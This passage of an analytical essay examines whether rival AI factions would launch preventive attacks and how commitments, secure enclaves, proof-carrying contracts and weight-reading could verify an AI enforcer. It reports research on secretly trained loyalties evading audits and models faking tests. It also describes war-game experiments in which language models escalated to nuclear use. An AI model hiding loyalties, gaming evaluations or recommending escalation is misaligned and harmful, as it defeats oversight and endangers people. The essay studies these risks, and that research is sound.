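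The proof depends on the strong assumptions that players can't fake what they disclose and that their programs control their behaviour. It also assumes that they start with the same probability estimates, can all see a shared random signal, and have coordinated on which outcome to aim for. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no human institution or AI system at the time had the necessary abilities. Even with these abilities, players might fail to agree on which of many peaceful outcomes to choose.

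If two programs each wait for the other to cooperate, they could wait forever. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton make their programs cooperate unconditionally with a small probability. A program that cheats can exploit this, but if the probability is 1 per cent, its expected gain is at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

They also suggest a way to keep secrets in a program's code from leaking. The AI systems would put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies could read each other's code but could not act outside it. The copies would report only what each side had agreed to reveal. If one tried to send out anything else, the box would delete everything inside.

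A simpler version of this already exists. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the British government's AI safety institute tested a model from the company Anthropic inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer. The design hid Anthropic's model from the institute and the institute's biology questions from Anthropic. The test ran in under two hours, but it used an old public model and public questions, so neither side risked revealing real secrets.

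### What the weights contain and what the system will do

A rival who could read all of a modern AI system's files would still not know what it will do. The system's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Even after working out what the weights encode, the rival would have to predict how the system will act in situations nobody has tested.

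AI systems have become surprisingly good at part of the first problem. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a test in which AI models had to identify which of two small language models had been tampered with by reading their raw weights, without running either. OpenAI's Astra found a model poisoned during training in all ten attempts. When the tampering came after training, Astra mostly misunderstood the effect. It concluded that the model would stop writing too early, but a trigger word actually made the model write gibberish. *Weight Oracles* (2026) explores training language models to read weights, and treats whether they can describe what a network has learned as an open question.

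Testing a treaty partner's AI system may reveal enough to reject it, but a clean result is not enough to trust it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that behavioural tests can miss a loyalty to one party that someone has trained into a model. A faction that secretly trained such a loyalty into a jointly built AI enforcer would win the whole dispute without a war. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that a dishonest party might recognise a test and fake the result, which is one reason to ask for a model's training history as well.

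*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check, with little computation, that an answer came from the model a company claims to use. This could stop a faction from swapping the agreed enforcer for another system, but it can't show that the agreed enforcer will behave well in the future.

The lack of working verification tools seems a bigger obstacle than the mathematical limits on verification. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem, a 1953 result which implies that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will always behave safely. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that even simple properties of ordinary neural networks can be impractical to verify. But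 two factions need only one enforcer that both can check, and they can reject any design that is too complicated.

A treaty may also be enforceable without predicting behaviour. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent must attach to each action a proof that the action keeps to the agreed terms. A separate program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof is wrong. In the paper's example, a travel agency's AI cannot spend more than a family's budget of 2,000 euros, whatever its motives. The guarantee holds only if the agent has no other way of affecting the world. Such a system could therefore control jointly held weapons, but not a drone factory that one faction had kept secret.

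### Promises that collide

Better ways to make commitments can cause wars. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, imagines two systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a disputed resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. In the data-centre example, the two factions would then fight even though the declining one would have accepted 40 per cent and the rising one 20 per cent.

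Each system could promise to withdraw its demand if the other had made an incompatible one. But a rival that knew this would have a reason to demand more, so both might prefer to make their demands unconditional. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore recommends agreeing on less destructive ways to fight. In one of its examples, a failed negotiation would lead one system to set off a doomsday device. The two could commit beforehand to fight for control without such devices, while making the same demands. Each would agree only if it expected that a less destructive fight would not encourage the other to demand more.

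Clifton adds that small improvements in credibility could make matters worse, because a system that can commit to carrying out threats may make more of them. He also gives more weight than *Freeing Thucydides* does to systems that value a rival's losses. He thinks extreme spite is unlikely, but milder forms could arise if training rewarded systems for beating opponents rather than for doing well. If each faction in the data-centre example valued every unit its rival lost as much as half a unit of its own gain, the bargaining range would shrink from between 40 and 80 per cent to between about 53 and 67 per cent, leaving much less room for error. If they valued a rival's losses as highly as their own gains, the range would disappear.

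### Who has to move first?

The rising faction has to make the first concession while it is still the weaker side. Suppose it admits inspectors, who learn enough to raise the declining faction's chance of winning an immediate war from 60 to 80 per cent. Attacking is then worth 8 − 2 = 6 to the declining faction, more than the 5 it would get from half the data centres. The rising faction would have caused the attack it was trying to prevent, much as Carthage made itself easier to destroy by handing over its weapons.

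The declining faction also takes a risk if it holds back. Its chance of winning a war falls while the two sides build an enforcer, and the rising faction could insist on better terms for itself before they switch the enforcer on.

A safer first step would be for the rising faction to give its rival a veto over only its new computers, since a veto over its existing ones would let the rival shut it down. If this kept the declining faction's chance of winning at 60 per cent, peace could be worth up to 4.6 to it, compared with 4 for attacking, and the two sides would have time to build a more permanent arrangement. But better software could still make the rising faction stronger without new computers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that even a mutual veto over existing computing power could become insufficient if the two sides' technology and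 wealth diverge too much.

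## Do people and language models strike out of fear in experiments?

The arguments that AI factions would attack one another and that promises would stop them rest mostly on theory, but laboratory experiments can test parts of both. The most useful experiments separate fear from greed by making an attack cost money and bring the attacker only protection.

### A button that costs money to push

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi built a game of this kind in *Preemptive strike* (2013). Two strangers at separate computers each start with 1,500 yen and have a button on the screen. If neither pushes it within a minute, both keep all their money. Whoever pushes first pays 100 yen, makes the other player lose 1,000 and disables the other player's button. The attacker ends up with 1,400 yen, 100 less than if neither had pushed.

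In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a later study that used the same game, almost half of the participants pushed the button. In another version, only one of the two players had a working button, so that player had nothing to fear. One person out of 26 pushed it. A spiteful player could have hurt the other person in either version, so nearly all the attacks in the first version seem to have come from fear.

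The 2017 study repeated the two-button game with 176 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. Each had 1,000 yen, and an attack destroyed 500 of the other player's yen instead of 1,000 as before. Of these students, 19.3 per cent attacked. The instructions avoided words such as "attack" and "defense", so the students were not role-playing a war. The experimenters also grouped the students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but students attacked members of the other group exactly as often as members of their own.

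Simunovic's thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, argues that players had no good reason to expect the other person to want to attack. The payoffs suggest that many of them did. Let *h* be the chance that the other player pushes, and suppose that if both push, each is equally likely to be first. In the 2013 game, pushing is then worth 1,400 − 450*h* yen and holding back is worth 1,500 − 1,000*h* yen, so pushing is better if *h* is above about 18 per cent. Almost half of the players pushed, so they were right to fear each other, though only because the others were afraid too. In the 2017 game the threshold is 33 per cent and only 19 per cent attacked, so pushing reduced players' earnings on average.

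Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, used a longer game. Two players earn money over many rounds, and in any round one can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can no longer strike back. They ran four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite, but players strongly feared it from each other, and mutual trust made attacks considerably rarer.

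These games show that ordinary people will pay to remove a rival's power to hurt them, even when the rival has nothing to gain by using it. But they test pre-emption rather than prevention, because neither player is growing stronger and the danger is that the other might strike at any moment.

### A rival that will be stronger next round

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) used a game closer to the bargaining model. Students in Nanjing, China, divided a prize of 10 tokens in each of two stages. In each stage, a rising player offers a share to a declining player, who can accept or fight. A fight costs each player 5 tokens, ends the game and gives the winner all 20. The declining player has an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only 30 per cent in the second.

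Fighting at once is therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player can hand over at most 10 in the first stage. A promise to share the second prize faces the commitment problem, because by then a fight would be worth only 6 − 5 = 1 token to the declining player. Only the declining player can start a fight, so fear of a surprise attack cannot be a motive.

Abbink and colleagues also ran six variations, with 470 participants in all. The table shows how often declining players fought in the first stage.

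| Version | Participants | Fought at once |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 80 | 56.6% |
| First-stage chance of winning is 70%, not 80% | 80 | 41.0% |
| Rising player's promise is binding | 70 | 44.3% |
| Two minutes of chat before each round | 80 | 28.9% |
| Same opponent for all 20 rounds | 80 | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs each player 9 tokens | 40 | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs each player 1 token | 40 | 71.8% |

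The declining players were right to distrust promises, because rising players in the basic game offered an average of 8.3 tokens in the first stage and less than half a token in the second. What rising players said beforehand about the second stage had no measurable effect on whether their opponents fought. Even when a rising player offered all 10 tokens at once, the declining player still fought 46.8 per cent of the time. Fighting was then worth only one extra token on average and carried a one-in-five chance of ending 5 tokens down.

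The paper treats the second row of the table as a test of whether a larger power shift causes more wars. It is a weak test, because the declining player's later chance of winning was 30 per cent in both versions. The versions differed in the chance of winning now, which was higher in the basic game and made an immediate fight worth 11 tokens instead of 9. Someone who liked good odds and did not care about the future would also have fought more often in the basic game. A better test would have kept the chance of winning now at 80 per cent and varied the later chance.

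The binding promise is a cleaner comparison because the odds and costs were the same as in the basic game. It cut fighting by 12 percentage points, which supports the idea that the commitment problem causes some wars. Fighting continued partly because rising players often offered too little. In 42 per cent of cases they bound themselves to a total of less than 11 tokens, the value of a fight, and their opponents then fought about 60 per cent of the time. Opponents still fought 32 per cent of the time when the binding offer was 11 or more.

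Chat worked better than binding promises, which standard theory does not predict. It let players agree on an even split, either 5 tokens in each stage or all 10 in the first. But the players were students with about $10 each at stake. A government that expects to lose its independence has more reason than they did both to ignore friendly messages and to fear the fight.

In 2011, the political scientist Dustin Tingley tested a different prediction of the theory, that patience makes a declining side more dangerous. He used a bargaining game with no fixed last round. According to Abbink and colleagues, he found more preventive wars when the discount factor, which represents patience, was higher, and this supports the prediction.

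In both bargaining experiments the two sides were dividing a prize, so the player who was losing power fought partly to win something. The button game has no prize, but it also has no shift in power.

### Language models with nuclear weapons

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early test in which language models ran eight simulated countries. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), all five models escalated in some way, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available, and arms races developed quickly.

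In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave newer models a more detailed crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

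At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. Each model took part in 14 games:

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear level | Chose all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | once |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | never |

The figures in the middle column may slightly overstate the number of actual nuclear strikes, because they seem to count every action above a certain step, including two that are threats against cities. Still, no model in any game chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The most peaceful action any of them took was to return its forces to where they had started.

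Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to escalate. It reached the nuclear level in one of its six open-ended games, and lost all four that it played against other models. In the eight games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six. In one of these, the side holding more territory after turn 15 would win an entire mineral concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that the alternative was certain defeat, used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. The simulation sometimes raised a nuclear action by a few steps to imitate accidents, and two of GPT-5.2's games ended in all-out nuclear war this way after it had chosen something less extreme.

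This looks more like a last gamble than a preventive war. GPT-5.2 was losing a contest that was about to end, and it would not face a stronger rival afterward. The games with deadlines also had different stories. The open-ended games concerned alliances and shifting power, while those with deadlines included a plot to overthrow the government and an expected nuclear attack. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

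Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, on turn 4 of a scenario about fear of a first strike. According to its briefing, whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and failing to act meant "certain destruction", so Gemini did roughly what the briefing recommended. By then, its opponent had also been stepping up its use of nuclear weapons. When Claude played the same scenario against Gemini, it began by pulling its forces back because the intelligence about the enemy's plans was only moderately reliable, and it went on to win. An alarming prompt therefore makes the result hard to interpret, even though it does not determine it.

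Payne came closest to testing preventive war in two scenarios where a declining power faces a rising one. He reports that in every one of these games, models argued for acting before the balance shifted. But the decline was described only in the briefing. Under the rules, forces changed only through combat losses, so a model would not have grown weaker relative to its rival by waiting. The declining power's briefing included a warning that backing down would set off "a cascade of challenges globally", and Claude later justified a nuclear threat by citing its position as "the declining hegemon" and "cascade effects globally". Because this justification resembles the briefing, it is poor evidence that Claude had worked out the logic of prevention for itself.

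The scoring also rewarded aggression, because whichever side escalated further generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A model might therefore have fired a nuclear weapon out of fear, or just because the scoring favored escalation.

### A simpler game with fewer stories

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) used a game with no countries or crises. Two copies of a model chose in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Chupilkin gave the models only a ranking of the outcomes, from best to worst: attacking alone, peace, a mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. He ran 320 games, 20 for each model in each version. The table gives the share that ended in war.

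| Model | Basic game | Three players | Known to last 10 periods | Players can send messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All models | 65% | 81% | 100% | 43% |

Adding a third player would produce more wars even if each player were as peaceful as before, because any one of them can start a war. But individual players also became more aggressive. By Chupilkin's counts, about 49 per cent of players attacked in the basic game and 62 per cent with three players. Non-binding messages lowered the figure to about 26 per cent, and non-binding talk also made war less likely among the students in Nanjing.

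The 49 per cent is close to the share of people who pushed the button in 2013, but the two numbers measure different things. In the button game, peace is the best outcome for everyone, so only fear gives a player a reason to attack. In Chupilkin's game, a player can also attack for gain, because attacking a peaceful opponent brings the best outcome. GPT-5 gave both motives in one explanation, writing that attacking would yield its best outcome if others did nothing and avoid its worst if they attacked.

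The effect of a known ending also suggests that these wars were mostly not preventive. A preventive attacker should be less willing to attack when little of the future is left, but Chupilkin's models attacked more when they knew which period would be the last. Several reasoned backwards from that period, concluding that nobody would cooperate then and so nobody would cooperate earlier either. Tingley's human players, by contrast, became more warlike when the future mattered more.

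Other experiments have found models to be peaceful. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had models share network capacity and compete as firms choosing how much to produce. The models tended to cooperate when they played several rounds and could both gain. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey, concludes that language models rarely betray a partner first in repeated games but usually respond in kind. Neither result contradicts Payne's or Chupilkin's, because all these results depend heavily on the rules, the wording and the model. For example, Claude Sonnet started no wars in Chupilkin's basic game, while a model of the same name threatened to destroy cities in most of Payne's games.

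### Playing a part

Language models learn from text that includes Cold War strategy, histories of 1914 and novels in which nuclear crises go wrong. A model playing a threatened superpower may continue the story the way such stories usually go. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models were most aggressive when told to play the United States. Fear of being overtaken can hardly explain that, since the United States is usually the strongest country in the scenario.

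Payne replies that his three models behaved very differently with the same Cold War material, so the setting can't have determined what they did. He is right, but the models could still have been playing the same role in different ways. He also had them write out their assessments before choosing so that they could not invent reasons afterwards, though an explanation written first may still not be what produced the choice. Chupilkin is more cautious and treats the models' private reasoning as text generated under instructions, not as a view into their minds.

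Losing also has no real consequences for a model. The Hokkaido students went home with less money if someone attacked them. When Gemini's simulated cities are destroyed, it loses no resources and no ability to pursue anything it might want outside the game. An experiment like this can't show whether an AI system with something to protect would accept a real loss to keep it.

Still, if an army gave one of these models a briefing like Payne's and let the model act on its answer, it could do the same harm whether it was afraid or only playing someone who was. The war games are reasonable evidence about what models may recommend when people put them in that position, but much weaker evidence about whether AI factions would decide to eliminate rivals for their own safety.

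The small number of models also weakens this evidence. Twenty runs of one model are more like one person answering the same question 20 times than like 20 people answering it once, so Chupilkin's 320 games are evidence about only four models. Payne tested three models in 21 games and expected newer versions to replace them soon, which has since happened.

### A cleaner test

None of these experiments combines a costly attack, nothing to capture and a real power shift that the experimenter varies at random. A fairly simple game could combine all three. Two players, A and B, each start with 100 points. In the first round, only A can act, and A can give up 10 points to disable B for good but captures nothing. In the second round, B may gain the power to take 40 of A's points and keep them. A computer sets the chance of this at random, and both players see it before A decides.

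If A expects B to use any power it gets, the choice looks like this:

| Chance that B gains power | Value of waiting | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 90 |
| 20% | 92 | 90 |
| 75% | 70 | 90 |

Attacks in the first row would reveal spite, confusion or a habit of playing the aggressor. Any extra attacks in the last row would have to come from the power shift, because the cost, the wording and the lack of plunder are the same. B cannot strike in the first round, so pre-emption can't explain them either. In a further version, B could bind itself not to take the points. If attacks then fell sharply, the commitment problem would be a major reason for them.

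With language models, experimenters would also need to vary the wording. They could run the same game once as a struggle between rival powers and once with options called "1" and "2", as the Japanese experimenters did to avoid mentioning attack. If the extra attacks disappeared in the neutral version, the war story probably caused them.

Making the loss matter to a model is harder. An experimenter could replace the points with computing time that the model needs to finish a task. An attack would then use up some of the model's remaining time, and a stronger rival could later take much more. The experiment could show whether the model sacrifices part of its own work to disable a competitor that has not yet done anything to it.
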